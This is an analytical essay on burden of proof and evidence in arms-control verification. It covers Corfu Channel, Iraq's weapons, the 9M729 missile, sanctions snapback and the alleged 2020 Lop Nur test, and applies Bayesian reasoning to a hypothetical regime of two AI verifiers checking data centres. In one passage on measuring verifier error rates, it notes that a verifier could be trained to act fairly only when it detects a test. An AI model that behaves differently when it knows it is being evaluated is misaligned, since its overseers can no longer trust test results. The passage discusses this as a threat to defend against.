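The Court's 1949 judgment kept the burden of proof on Britain even though Albania controlled the waters where the mines were found. That control did not by itself prove that Albania knew of the mines. But because such control often prevents the victim from obtaining direct proof, the Court allowed Britain "a more liberal recourse to inferences of fact and circumstantial evidence". The inferences still had to leave no room for reasonable doubt.

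Britain met this test. Albania had kept a close watch on the channel, and naval experts who visited the coast concluded that lookouts would have seen anyone laying the mines. The Court held that Albania must have known about them and was responsible for failing to warn approaching ships. It did not accept Britain's further claim that Yugoslavia had laid the mines with Albania's help.

The rule is a compromise between the two ways of allocating the burden of proof. An accuser without access can use indirect evidence and can count the other side's failure to explain itself as one fact among others, but it cannot win on that failure alone. This is appropriate because innocent states also have secrets.

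Britain refused, on grounds of naval secrecy, to produce orders that might have shown whether its ships had entered the channel to intimidate Albania, and the Court drew no conclusion from the refusal. To secure evidence, Britain had also swept the channel for mines without Albania's consent. The Court relied on what the sweep had found but ruled that the sweep had violated Albania's sovereignty, so an accuser's lack of evidence does not entitle it to seize some.

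### Iraq, 2002–03

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council placed the burden of proof on Iraq. Resolution 687 required Iraq to declare its chemical and biological weapons and longer-range missiles within 15 days and to let international inspectors supervise their destruction. Restrictions on Iraqi exports would end only when the Council agreed that Iraq had done everything required. Any permanent member could veto that decision, so the restrictions stayed in place in cases of doubt.

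There were good reasons for this. Iraq had used chemical weapons against Iran and its own Kurdish population, and until 1995 it denied having made biological weapons. In the summer of 1991 it had also secretly destroyed many weapons without inspectors present and with few records, which broke the resolution and left Iraq unable to prove later what had happened to them.

In November 2002, the Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1441, which declared Iraq in "material breach" and gave it a final opportunity to comply. Iraq had 30 days to provide an accurate and complete declaration of its weapons programmes. It also had to give inspectors immediate access to any site and let them interview anyone they chose in private. False statements or omissions in the declaration, together with a failure to cooperate, would be a further breach.

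The roughly 12,000 pages Iraq submitted that December resolved few of the old questions. In January 2003 Hans Blix, who led the UN inspectors of chemical and biological weapons and missiles, told the Council about an Iraqi air force document that recorded the use of 13,000 chemical bombs in the war against Iran. Iraq had declared using 19,500. The 6,500 bombs unaccounted for would have held about 1,000 tonnes of chemical agent. Iraq also said it had destroyed its anthrax in 1991, but gave no convincing evidence.

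A gap in the accounts could mean at least three things: hidden weapons, destroyed weapons, or bad bookkeeping. Blix warned the Council in February against jumping to the conclusion that the missing items existed, though he did not rule it out. His staff were less cautious about anthrax, and in March reported a "strong presumption" that about 10,000 litres had escaped destruction and might still exist. The US secretary of state, Colin Powell, presented the unexplained quantities to the Council as part of the case that Iraq had active weapons programmes. He argued that it was Iraq's responsibility to disarm, not the inspectors' responsibility to find what it had hidden.

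The inspectors meanwhile carried out more than 700 inspections at about 400 sites, usually with prompt access. They found some empty chemical warheads and a type of missile that exceeded the permitted range, and Iraq began destroying the missiles when told to. They found no stocks of chemical or biological weapons. Mohamed ElBaradei, head of the IAEA, reported no sign that Iraq had revived its nuclear weapons programme. Blix said that verifying the remaining disarmament tasks would take months, and the invasion began less than two weeks later.

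Iraq did try to meet its burden late in the process. It supplied the names of people who had taken part in the 1991 destruction and dug up bomb fragments at a disposal site. Blix doubted that soil samples could establish how much agent Iraq had poured into the ground.

After the invasion, the US-led Iraq Survey Group spent more than a year looking for the weapons. In its 2004 report, the group concluded that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical stockpile in 1991 and had not resumed production, although Saddam Hussein wanted to rebuild his capabilities once sanctions ended. The group found only small numbers of old chemical munitions. It later reported that members of the biological programme had dumped anthrax near one of Saddam's palaces and been too frightened to tell the regime. According to GCSP, much of the earlier evidence "had been wrongly assessed".

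The formula for silence helps to explain the mistake. Suppose an Iraq without weapons had only a 30% chance of being able to prove that it had destroyed them. Before the inspectors returned, outsiders had little chance of finding a hidden stockpile, so Iraq's failure to account for the material had a likelihood ratio of about 1.4 (1 divided by 0.7). Now suppose that by March the inspectors would have had a 50% chance of finding a stockpile if one existed. The ratio would then be about 0.7 (0.5 divided by 0.7), and the lack of evidence from both sides would have been slight evidence of innocence. A government that was initially 90% sure of Iraq's guilt would have been 93% sure before the inspections and still 87% sure after them. The numbers are invented, but they suggest why neither Iraq's missing paperwork nor the inspectors' failure to find weapons should have changed many minds.

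The reversed burden was defensible for the responses the Council originally attached to it. Continued inspections did little harm to an innocent Iraq, and Iraq's failure to account for its weapons was itself a breach, whether or not the weapons still existed. But the United States and Britain used doubts about the weapons to justify an invasion. For an invasion, F, the harm from acting on a false finding, was enormous. They needed strong evidence that the weapons existed, and a rule that resolved doubts against Iraq could not provide it.

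### The secret evidence on Russia's 9M729 missile

Iraq could not produce evidence that would have cleared it. In the dispute over the INF Treaty, the United States said it had evidence of a Russian violation but would not show it to Russia. The treaty prohibited both countries from having ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in US-Russian Arms Control* (Podvig and Woolf, 2019) traces how slowly the details of the American charge emerged.

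| Date | What the United States did |
|---|---|
| 2013 | Raised its concerns with Russia in private |
| 2014 | Publicly accused Russia of a violation, without naming the missile |
| Late 2016 | Met Russia in the treaty's own commission, for the first time on this issue |
| Late 2017 | Named the missile as the 9M729 |
| November 2018 | Publicly explained how the missile broke the treaty |
| February 2019 | Gave six months' notice of withdrawal |

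The accusation rested on two sets of tests. American officials said Russia had first flown the missile beyond 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, then tested it over shorter distances from a mobile one. The treaty allowed long-range tests from a fixed launcher if the missile was meant for ships or aircraft, but not if Russia later put the same missile on a mobile launcher. So the charge depended on whether both sets of tests had used the same missile. Podvig and Woolf think the United States had convincing evidence that they had, but it never released that evidence to Russia or the public.

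Russia denied the allegations and complained that it had received no proof. It apparently maintained that the missile in the long-range tests was a different one. It also made its own accusations, including that American land-based missile-defence launchers could fire cruise missiles. In January 2019, it displayed the 9M729's launch canister to journalists and foreign military officers and gave the missile's range as 480 kilometres, but seeing the canister could not have settled how far the missile flew. The United States and most of its allies did not attend.

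Podvig and Woolf consider it virtually certain that Russia knew which missile the United States meant, but the vagueness of the charge still gave Russia an excuse. An innocent state cannot know what to disclose until the accuser names the missile, so its silence before then is weak evidence. Once the United States had named the missile and described the tests, Russia could have offered technical data on both missiles or a side-by-side inspection, and its failure to do so was more suspicious. An agreement could require an accuser to identify the object, the date and the rule before the accused has any duty to produce evidence.

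The United States persuaded its allies by showing some of them the evidence in private. In July 2018, the NATO allies jointly said that, without a credible answer from Russia, the most plausible assessment was that Russia was in violation. They were in effect relying on Russia's silence as well as on evidence that the public could not see. That November, the Dutch government said it could confirm the missile's development from its own information, and in December NATO's foreign ministers endorsed the American finding outright.

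Agreement among allies is weaker evidence than it looks if they all rely on one government's intelligence, and the NATO allies also depended on the United States for their defence. The Dutch statement was stronger evidence because the Dutch government claimed to have a separate source. A neutral state could judge these claims well only by looking at how often these governments had been right before, and Iraq had damaged the United States' record.

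Podvig and Woolf contrast the 9M729 dispute with that over the Krasnoyarsk radar, where the two sides agreed on most of the facts. Anyone could see where the radar stood and which way it faced. In 1987, the Soviet Union let three members of the US Congress visit, and Soviet representatives later had to concede that the radar was poorly suited to space tracking, its stated purpose. No similar visit was available for the 9M729, because the INF Treaty's inspections had ended in 2001. The American government also wanted Russia to admit a violation before it would discuss remedies, so Russia would have had to concede the case to learn what the evidence was.

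### How voting rules allocate the burden

A treaty can allocate the burden of persuasion without mentioning proof, through what happens by default when a council cannot agree. Whoever dislikes that default has to find the votes to change it.

| Decision | Default | Votes needed to change the default | Who loses if the council is divided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention | The inspection goes ahead | 31 of 41 | The accused |
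| On-site inspection under the test-ban treaty | No inspection | 30 of 51 | The accuser |
| New UN sanctions | No sanctions | 9 of 15, with no veto | The accuser |
| "Snapback" of UN sanctions on Iran | Sanctions return | 9 of 15, with no veto | The accused |

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any party can demand a "challenge inspection" of another. The Executive Council can stop the inspection if, within 12 hours, three-quarters of all its members vote that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention. The accuser and the accused take no part in that decision.

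If 40% of a council's members favoured an inspection, 30% opposed it and 30% abstained, the chemical weapons inspection would go ahead easily, because only 12 of the 41 members would have voted to stop it. The test-ban inspection would fail because it would have only 20 of the 30 votes it needs. An abstention therefore helps the accuser under the chemical weapons treaty and the accused under the test-ban treaty, so a government that abstains to avoid offending anyone still helps one side.

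For inspections, the chemical weapons rule better reflects the consequences of error, since even a fairly low probability of a violation can justify a visit. However, the rule has been little tested in practice, as no state requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years. Although the default favoured the requesting state, that state still faced political repercussions for making the accusation and the risk of finding nothing.

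The snapback mechanism in the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran applied a similar default to a much harsher response. The deal lifted UN sanctions in return for limits on Iran's nuclear programme. Under Security Council Resolution 2231, any participant in the deal could notify the Council of what it believed to be "significant non-performance", without having to prove it to the Council. The sanctions would then return after 30 days unless the Council adopted a resolution to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that resolution, so a single Western veto would have been enough to bring the sanctions back. Russia and China could not use their vetoes to protect Iran, because vetoing the resolution would only have helped restore the sanctions.

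France, Germany and the United Kingdom triggered the procedure on 28 August 2025. They cited, among other things, a stock of enriched uranium more than 40 times the deal's limit. On 19 September, a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted received four votes in favour and nine against, with two abstentions. Russia and China then proposed a six-month delay, which failed by the same margin. The sanctions returned at 8 p.m. New York time on 27 September (midnight Greenwich Mean Time).

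Iran's uranium stock was largely undisputed. Iran argued that its breaches of the limits were a lawful response to the American withdrawal from the deal in 2018. Iran, Russia and China also said that the three European governments had no right to use snapback because they had failed to honour their own commitments and had skipped the deal's procedure for settling disputes. In their view, the restored sanctions had no legal force and Resolution 2231 expired on schedule in October 2025.

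The United States had tried to trigger snapback in 2020, two years after it left the deal. Thirteen of the Council's 15 members objected that the United States was no longer a participant, and most governments ignored its announcement that the sanctions were back. In 2025, many more states accepted snapback, including all European Union members, but Russia and China did not. The default meant that their votes were not needed, but enforcing the sanctions still depended partly on their cooperation.

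## What to believe when two verifiers disagree

A voting rule determines what a divided council does, but not what its members should believe. In the data-centre example, the accuser's AI verifier reports "violation" and the host's reports "compliant". This disagreement is usually still evidence about whether a violation occurred, and its weight depends on how often each verifier makes each kind of mistake.

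### The weight of a split verdict

An alarm in the example multiplies the odds of a violation by 18. A "compliant" report has the opposite effect. A state that cheated has a 10% chance of receiving one and a state that complied has a 95% chance, so its likelihood ratio is 0.10 / 0.95, or about 0.105. If the verifiers' errors are independent, Bayes' rule allows a government to multiply the two ratios together. With a 10% prior, the odds start at 1 to 9:

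- Two alarms: 1/9 × 18 × 18 = 36, a probability of 97%.
- One alarm and one clearance: 1/9 × 18 × 0.105 = 0.21, a probability of 17%.
- Two clearances: 1/9 × 0.105 × 0.105 = 0.0012, a probability of about 0.1%.

Counting cases gives the same answers. Out of 1,000 cases, the two verifiers would on average report as follows.

| Reports | State cheated | State complied | Probability of a violation |
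|---|---|---|---|
| Both "violation" | 81 | 2.25 | 97% |
| One of each | 18 | 85.5 | 17% |
| Both "compliant" | 1 | 812.25 | 0.1% |

A split therefore raises the probability of a violation from 10% to 17%. That is above the 10% threshold at which a government should ask for a visit, but far below the 60% needed to suspend benefits. The first alarm alone would have put the probability at 67%, so a government that acted on it would have suspended benefits.

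A split points weakly towards guilt because these verifiers miss violations more often (10%) than they raise false alarms (5%). If the two rates were equal, the reports would cancel exactly. If both verifiers were more cautious, catching 70% of violations with a false-alarm rate of 1%, a split would mean a 70% chance of a violation. One clearance could not outweigh an alarm because the verifiers would miss so many violations, not because either was biased.

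These figures assume that the two verifiers' errors are independent. If the same misleading records fool both, a second alarm adds less evidence. If the verifiers always err together, the second alarm adds none, and the probability stays at 67%.

### When a verifier favours its own side

A government that builds its own verifier has a motive to make it lenient towards its own laboratories. Suppose the host's verifier reports only 20% of the host's violations and has a false-alarm rate of 1%. It would clear a guilty host 80% of the time and an innocent one 99% of the time, so its clearance has a likelihood ratio of 0.81 and changes the odds of a violation only slightly. If the other verifier reports a violation and the host's does not, the odds are 1/9 × 18 × 0.81, or 1.6 to 1, and a violation is 62% likely.

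An alarm from the same verifier, however, is 20 times as likely if the host cheated as if it complied. That makes it slightly stronger evidence than an alarm from the accuser's verifier, because a lenient verifier is unlikely to accuse its own side falsely.

Suppose instead that the host's verifier is sound, while the accuser's catches 95% of violations but also raises an alarm in half of all compliant cases. An alarm from the accuser's verifier then has a likelihood ratio of only 1.9. If that verifier raises an alarm and the host's finds no violation, the odds of a violation are 1/9 × 1.9 × 0.105, or about 1 to 45, which is a probability of about 2%.

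| Which verifier is biased | Likelihood ratio of the accuser's alarm | Likelihood ratio of the host's clearance | Probability after a split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 18 | 0.105 | 17% |
| The host's | 18 | 0.81 | 62% |
| The accuser's | 1.9 | 0.105 | 2% |
| Both | 1.9 | 0.81 | 15% |

The accuser will say that the second row applies and the host will say that the third does. Even if they agree on the prior, the chip records and what each verifier reported, their estimates can differ by 60 percentage points. The accuser should suspend benefits at 62% but shouldn't even ask for a visit at 2%. The two governments are therefore really arguing about error rates, even though they appear to be arguing about a training run. More argument about the training run won't help much, because each side will discount what the other's verifier concludes about it.

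### Measuring error rates on known cases

Two rivals can measure error rates together, though they can't do the same for intentions. The secretariat in the example could assemble cases in which it knows the truth, mixing staged violations with compliant operations that look suspicious. It would give both verifiers the same records without saying which cases were which, collect their verdicts under seal, and count the mistakes.

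A small test would reveal gross bias. If it included ten violations, a verifier with a 90% hit rate would find at least eight of them 93% of the time, while one with a 20% hit rate would do so less than once in 10,000 tests. Twenty compliant cases would be enough to tell a 5% false-alarm rate from a 50% one. A verifier with the 5% rate would almost always raise three false alarms or fewer, while one with the 50% rate would do so about once in 800 tests.

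Small error rates take much longer to establish. To be reasonably confident that a verifier's false-alarm rate is below 1%, the parties would need about 300 compliant cases with no alarms. They might settle for knowing that neither verifier is badly biased, which would at least rule out the most extreme rows of the table.

The main weakness is that a government could submit a fair verifier for the test and use a different one afterwards, or train its verifier to give fair results only when it detects a test. Mixing the staged cases into the verifier's ordinary work would make both tricks harder. The verifier would also probably catch a determined cheat less often than it catches the staged cases, so the measured hit rate is best treated as an upper limit.

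In the 1988 Joint Verification Experiments, the United States and the Soviet Union each let the other's scientists measure a nuclear explosion at its test site. Michael Krepon recalls the experiments in a post collected in Arms Control Wonk's *The return of nuclear testing?* Two explosions are too few to measure an error rate, but they helped correct for one source of error, the geology.

### Turning two verdicts into one

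An agreement may need to combine the two verifiers' findings into a single answer, at least to decide whether a response becomes available. Two simple rules are to accept a finding of noncompliance from either verifier or to require one from both.

Suppose two verifiers err independently, and each detects 90% of violations and wrongly flags 5% of compliant states. If a finding by either verifier suffices, a violation escapes only when both miss it, which happens in 10% × 10% = 1% of cases, so the hit rate is 99%. A compliant state avoids a false alarm only when both clear it, which happens in 95% × 95% = 90.25% of cases, so the false-alarm rate is 9.75%. If both must find a violation, the hit rate is 90% × 90% = 81% and the false-alarm rate is 5% × 5% = 0.25%.

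| Rule | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Violations missed per 1,000 cases | False accusations per 1,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either suffices | 99% | 9.75% | 1 | 88 |
| One verifier alone | 90% | 5% | 10 | 45 |
| Both must agree | 81% | 0.25% | 19 | 2 |

The first and last rules differ only in how they treat splits. Acting on every split catches 18 more violations per 1,000 cases but also makes about 86 more false accusations. That is worthwhile only if a missed violation is more than 4.75 times as bad as a false accusation or, equivalently, if the threshold for action is below 17%.

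In the example, when the decision is whether to make a visit, a missed violation is nine times as harmful as a false accusation, so an alarm from either verifier should be enough. When the decision is whether to suspend benefits, a false accusation is 1.5 times as harmful as a missed violation, so both verifiers should agree. Suspending benefits on either verifier's alarm would be worse than never suspending them, because the harm from 88 false suspensions would exceed the gain from 99 correct ones.

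Relying on one verifier and ignoring the other is never the best choice in this example. Its error rates are exactly halfway between those of the other two rules, so it does no better than tossing a coin whenever the two verifiers disagree.

All of this changes if a verifier is biased. Under the "both must agree" rule, the host's verifier can veto any finding against the host. The next table gives the hit rate and then the false-alarm rate for each combination.

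| Rule | Host's verifier is lenient | Accuser's verifier is overeager |
|---|---|---|
| Either suffices | 92%, 6% | 99.5%, 52.5% |
| Both must agree | 18%, 0.05% | 85.5%, 2.5% |

With a lenient verifier and a veto, the host would get away with 82% of its violations. By Avenhaus's condition for compliance, an 18% chance of detection deters a state only if its gain from cheating is less than about a fifth of its loss from being caught. With an overeager verifier and no veto, more than half of compliant cases would end in an accusation. The "both" rule protects fairly well against a biased accuser and the "either" rule against a biased host, but neither rule protects against both kinds of bias.

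The rule also affects what kind of verifiers governments will build. A state gains by making its verifier more lenient if it holds a veto, or more suspicious if it can trigger a response alone. Error rates might therefore get worse after signing, which is a reason to repeat the tests the parties ran beforehand.

### A third verifier

A third verifier with the same error rates (90% hits and 5% false alarms) can break the tie. The probability of a violation rises from 17% to 79% if the third verifier also reports one, and falls to about 2% if it reports compliance.

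A two-out-of-three rule has a hit rate of 97.2% and a false-alarm rate of 0.7%, both better than a single verifier's. Per 1,000 cases, it misses about 3 violations and produces about 7 false accusations, compared with 19 and 2 when two verifiers are required to agree. It is the best rule considered so far for suspending benefits.

Majority voting also handles bias better. Suppose the host's verifier is as lenient as before and the accuser's is as overeager, but the third is sound. The two biased verifiers would mostly vote against each other, so the third would usually decide. The majority would have a hit rate of 88% and a false-alarm rate of 3%, close to what the sound verifier would achieve alone.

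The parties would therefore probably fight over the choice of a third verifier. One that belongs to an ally of one side, or relies on one side's data, adds much less evidence than an independent one would. A third verifier may also reach no verdict, as happened in a recent dispute over a possible nuclear test.

### The events near Lop Nur on 22 June 2020

On 6 February 2026, Thomas DiNanno, the US undersecretary of state for arms control, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that China had carried out secret nuclear tests, including one on 22 June 2020. This was the first time the United States had directly accused China of violating its obligations under the test-ban treaty, according to *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026). Both countries have signed the treaty but not ratified it. In 2019 the State Department had expressed only "concerns" about activities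 at Lop Nur, China's test site in Xinjiang.

China called the accusation groundless and a pretext for the United States to resume its own tests. President Trump had said in October 2025 that the United States would resume testing "on an equal basis" with other countries.

The treaty organisation, the CTBTO, responded the same day. In *Statement by Robert Floyd, Executive Secretary of the CTBTO*, Floyd (2026) said that its monitoring network had detected no event consistent with a nuclear test on the day of the alleged test. On 17 February Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, said that the alleged test took place at 09:18 GMT and had a magnitude of 2.75. Floyd (2026) said in another statement that day that the network had detected two very small seismic events at that time, 12 seconds apart. The network can identify a nuclear explosion only if the yield is at least about 500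 tonnes of TNT, and these events were far smaller. He said that nobody could assess their cause with confidence from the network's data alone.

Osugi (2026), in *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test*, finds it unclear why the second statement differed from the first. The two statements are compatible, though, because the network can register an event without being able to identify it. The first statement also concerned reports of tests in the hundreds of tonnes.

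The publicly known American case rests on data from a seismic station in Kazakhstan about 450 miles from Lop Nur. Brumfiel (2026) reported in *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* that Yeaw said there was "very little possibility" that the event was anything but a single explosion. Yeaw declined to say whether the United States had other intelligence. Six days later he used a milder phrase, "probable explosion", which he said he based on comparisons with past explosions and earthquakes, according to the Associated Press' *US sheds light on its allegation of Chinese nuclear test* (2026).

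Yeaw put the yield at 10 tonnes for a nuclear explosion or 5 tonnes for a conventional one. AFP's *Russia says new US nuclear tests could spur dangerous 'domino effect'* (2026) reports that this estimate assumes the device was in close contact with hard rock. But DiNanno had accused China of "decoupling", or setting off a device in a large underground cavity to muffle the shock. Liang cites a 2012 US National Academies report that says decoupling in rock could reduce the apparent yield by a factor of 20 to 40. The true yield of a nuclear explosion would then have been 200 to 400 tonnes.

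Outside analysts have examined several kinds of evidence:

- **Seismic waves.** NORSAR, a Norwegian foundation that monitors nuclear tests, found strong compressional waves compared with shear waves. Explosions often produce this pattern, but so can an earthquake, particularly when only one good station records it. Ben Dando, who heads NORSAR's verification work, told Brumfiel that the signal was weak and that the event could have been natural. NORSAR could neither confirm nor refute the allegation.
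- **Other small events.** Kitov (2026), in *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*, searched the CTBTO's data again with a more sensitive method, which compares new signals with those of past events. He found 30 events over three days in a region roughly 750 kilometres across, 12 of them on 22 June. Most occurred in the daytime, which suggests mining and other industry. He wrote without knowing the time of the alleged test and did not identify it among them.
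- **Satellite images.** Rodgers and Bermudez, in *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China’s Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, compared pictures of the northern tunnel area from 26 March and 25 June 2020 and saw no significant change. The test could have taken place elsewhere on the site, or in one of those tunnels without leaving any visible sign.
- **Radioactive traces.** Nobody has announced any. Osugi notes that these would be direct evidence of a nuclear explosion.

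### What is in dispute about the facts

Everyone who has analysed the data agrees that something happened at 09:18, but they disagree about almost everything else.

*China's Secret Nuclear Tests* (2026), from the German think tank SWP, takes the 12-second gap as support for the American charge. It suggests that the first signal was an explosion in a cavity and the second was the cavity collapsing. This fits poorly with Yeaw's description of a single explosion. The coordinates in Floyd's statement also place the two signals about 60 kilometres apart, whereas a collapse would occur at the site of the explosion. The locations of such weak events may be wrong by that much, but then they can't support the collapse theory either.

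| Question | The US government | Others |
|---|---|---|
| One event or two? | One | Floyd reports two, as does SWP |
| Where? | At Lop Nur | Floyd's coordinates are more than 100 km from the test site, according to Osugi; NORSAR could not fix the location precisely |
| Was it an explosion? | Probably | NORSAR says an explosion or an earthquake could have caused it |
| Was it nuclear? | Yes | Floyd says the data cannot establish the cause |
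| How large was it? | 10 tonnes, or more if China muffled it | NORSAR estimates 3 to 15 tonnes, according to Osugi |

The charge of a nuclear test requires several of these answers to be right at once. Suppose the event was 80% likely to be an explosion, and an explosion of this size near Lop Nur was 60% likely to be nuclear. The chance of a nuclear test would then be 48%. These numbers are invented, but they show that an explosion can be probable while a nuclear test is not. The treaty allows conventional explosions, as well as experiments with nuclear material that do not start a self-sustaining chain reaction. *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China* (2026), from the Polish institute PISM, points out that American analysts could have mistaken either for a banned test.

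In the two-verifier example, the United States reported a violation and China reported compliance. China would have denied the charge whether or not it was true, so its denial has a likelihood ratio close to 1. The CTBTO's failure to identify a test has little weight either, because a network that can identify explosions only above 500 tonnes would have missed one that looked like 10 tonnes. Some commentators wrongly treated this inability to verify as a clearance. The remaining evidence is the American report, so the dispute is largely about how often such reports are false.

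That rate warrants some caution. PISM recalls that in 1997 the CIA initially mistook an earthquake for a Russian nuclear test. Small events are also common in the region. If only 5% of the events Kitov found resembled an explosion at a single distant station, there would be one or two false candidates every three days. The strength of the evidence therefore depends on how American analysts chose this event. If other intelligence had already pointed to 22 June, a matching signal would be fairly strong evidence, but if they searched years of recordings for something suspicious, they were bound to find it.

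Known cases are too large to help much in estimating the false-alarm rate. RCTWG (2026), a tsunami work group in California, gives magnitudes of 4.9 to 6.5 for the ten documented tests at Lop Nur between 1990 and 1996. Seismic waves are ten times as large with each step of one magnitude, so even the smallest of those tests produced waves about 140 times as large as the 2020 event did. A method that separates explosions from earthquakes at magnitude 5 may not separate them at magnitude 2.75.

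A more relevant case came later, on 30 September 2026, when the United States set off conventional explosives underground to improve its ability to detect low-yield nuclear tests, according to The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment* (2026). The explosion took place in a tunnel and imitated a decoupled test, according to Trevithick's *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (2026). The experiment may well improve American analysis, but China has little reason to trust error rates that its accuser measured alone. In a joint version, both countries would set off conventional charges of about 5 tonnes at their test sites at undisclosed times, and seismologists from both countries would try to pick them out from the natural earthquakes.

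### Different standards for the same evidence

Suppose all these observers agreed that a nuclear test was 50% likely. Most of them could still say roughly what they have said. Dando was looking for "really strong conclusive evidence", and Floyd for an assessment he could make with confidence, so both would decline to call the event a test. SWP also considers the evidence inconclusive, but it advises Germany to consider seriously the possibility that China broke the norm against testing, and a 50% likelihood is more than enough to justify that advice. Only the American government would have to change its conclusion, because it has declared that a test took place.

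SWP also places more of the burden of proof on China. It gives weight to Beijing's failure to offer a convincing alternative explanation or respond to calls for transparency. According to Yeaw, China also refused to allow seismic stations as close to Lop Nur as the United States allows near its Nevada site. SWP reports that China declined the Biden administration's invitation to visit Nevada.

The weight of this refusal to cooperate depends on what China could have shown if it were innocent. If the event was a small earthquake, China would have no records of an experiment to hand over. But it could presumably publish recordings from stations much nearer than Kazakhstan, and these might settle whether the event was an earthquake. Its failure to do so is some evidence against China, though not much, because a nuclear power has reasons to keep observers away from its test site even if it follows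 the rules.

The American government may have had a low standard of proof for a different reason. If it already wanted to resume testing, a false accusation would have done it little harm. Hafemeister suspected something similar about the 1987 charge against the Soviet Union. China's claim that the accusation was a pretext fits this explanation, but the accusation could still be true even if it was convenient. Osugi considers the link between the accusation and American plans to test unclear.

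Some of the disagreement is about how to respond, and would remain even if the facts were certain. In the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026), its director, Daryl Kimball, said on 9 October that nobody had independently confirmed the accusations. He added that even if China did test in 2020, an American test in return would be a disaster, because other countries would follow and the United States would lose more than it gained. If he is right, M is negative for that response, and it would not be justified under any standard of proof. Rodgers and Bermudez also argue against a return to full-scale testing, whatever China did.

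A visit has a much lower threshold, and any of the estimates above would justify one. The treaty provides for on-site inspections, but only once it is in force. Floyd told the Conference on Disarmament on 23 February that the treaty's drafters had never meant the monitoring network to stand alone, and had added consultations, confidence-building measures and inspections to deal with explosions too small for the network to identify (*Statement from Dr. Robert Floyd*, 2026).

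The two governments may be moving towards a substitute. In September, Political Wire's *Trump Officials Press China On Suspected Nuclear Tests* (2026) relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report that American officials had been holding quiet talks with China about its nuclear arsenal. *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* (Atwood and Winkie, 2026) reported that by early October the United States was pushing for such visits. More than six years after the event, visitors would probably find few of the short-lived radioactive traces that inspectors could have looked for in the summer of 2020. Visits could help more with the next suspected test, especially if visitors installed seismic stations close enough to distinguish an explosion from an earthquake.

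## Verdicts short of "violation" and the responses attached to them

Apart from the American and Chinese governments, almost nobody who studied the event near Lop Nur was willing to say whether it was a nuclear test. Graded verdicts allow for such uncertainty by adding steps between "compliant" and "violation", such as "likely violation" or "unresolved". These intermediate verdicts can prevent a false accusation, but governments can also leave a dispute at that stage for decades. Their effect depends largely on what the parties have agreed to do next.

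### Four meanings of "unresolved"

A verifier can leave a case unresolved for at least four reasons, and each calls for a different next step.

| Why the case is unresolved | In the data-centre example | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| The evidence is evenly balanced | Chip records, electricity bills and a site visit conflict | Find a new kind of evidence, or decide by the costs of error |
| The evidence is too thin | Only one month of chip records has arrived | Collect more by a fixed date |
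| The host refused access | Inspectors cannot enter the building | Demand access and treat refusal as a separate breach |
| The verifiers split | One AI system reports a violation and the other does not | Test both on known cases, or add a third |

The U.S. Department of State's *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements* (2025), an annual report to Congress, says officials still found it difficult to tell some of Iran's permitted medical and defensive research from work that the Biological Weapons Convention prohibits. A peaceful programme and a weapons programme would both produce much of the activity officials could see, so the likelihood ratio for that activity is close to 1. More pictures of the same laboratories would change the assessment little. Orders or budgets that revealed the purpose of the work might change it a lot, but if the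 United States can't obtain any, it has to decide on the evidence it has.

The State Department believes that China's old biological weapons programme ran from the 1950s to at least the late 1980s, but it doesn't have enough information to determine whether China ever eliminated the programme. Looking for more documents is therefore more useful than arguing about the current estimate.

A state's refusal to allow access may violate an agreement whether or not the state is hiding anything. By the end of 2024, Iran had not adequately answered the IAEA's questions about possible undeclared nuclear material at two sites. The State Department judged that this and other failures to cooperate violated Iran's duty to accept inspections, even though the question about the material was unresolved. It also assessed that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon.

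A split between the verifiers calls for the joint tests discussed earlier.

The facts can also be clear when the law is not. *Technology and politics*, a 1980s chapter on verification from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), gives the example of the Soviet SS-19 missile. The United States considered it a "heavy" missile, a type that a 1972 agreement restricted, but the Soviet Union had never accepted the US definition of "heavy". Inspections could not have settled the dispute, because both sides already knew what the missile was.

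If the parties mistake a host state's refusal to cooperate for insufficient evidence and wait for more, the state gains by refusing. The opposite mistake may lead them to punish a state for failing to produce records that no longer exist, which was part of Iraq's trouble in 2003.

### When to withhold a decision

In 1970, the engineer C. K. Chow analysed machines that read printed characters. Such a machine can name a character or reject it and leave it for a person to read. Chow showed that the best rule is to reject a character whenever the probability of the machine's most likely answer falls below a threshold, which depends on how bad a rejection is compared with a mistake.

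The same reasoning applies to a government that can investigate before it decides whether to suspend benefits. P, M and F mean the same as before. Let d be the total loss from investigating first, including disruption, delay and the chance of still getting the answer wrong. The table gives the loss from each choice compared with the best choice if the truth were known.

| Choice | Loss if the host cheated | Loss if it complied | Average loss |
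|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | M | 0 | P × M |
| Suspend benefits | 0 | F | (1 − P) × F |
| Investigate first | d | d | d |

Investigating is better than doing nothing when P is above d/M, and better than suspending when P is below 1 − d/F. With the earlier values for suspending benefits (F = 3 and M = 2), the government should investigate when P is between d/2 and 1 − d/3, a range that shrinks as d rises.

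| Cost of investigating (d) | Investigate when the probability is |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 10% to 93% |
| 0.4 | 20% to 87% |
| 1.2 | Never |

The range vanishes at 1.2 because a government that picks the better of suspending and doing nothing never expects to lose more than that. Its expected loss reaches 1.2 only at a probability of exactly 60%, where the two choices are equally bad.

The option of a cheap investigation therefore raises the threshold for suspending benefits from 60% to 93%. A single alarm (67%) justified suspension when the only alternative was to do nothing, but now the government should investigate first. Two alarms (97%) still justify immediate suspension. After a split verdict (17%), the government should investigate if d is 0.2 but do nothing if it is 0.4.

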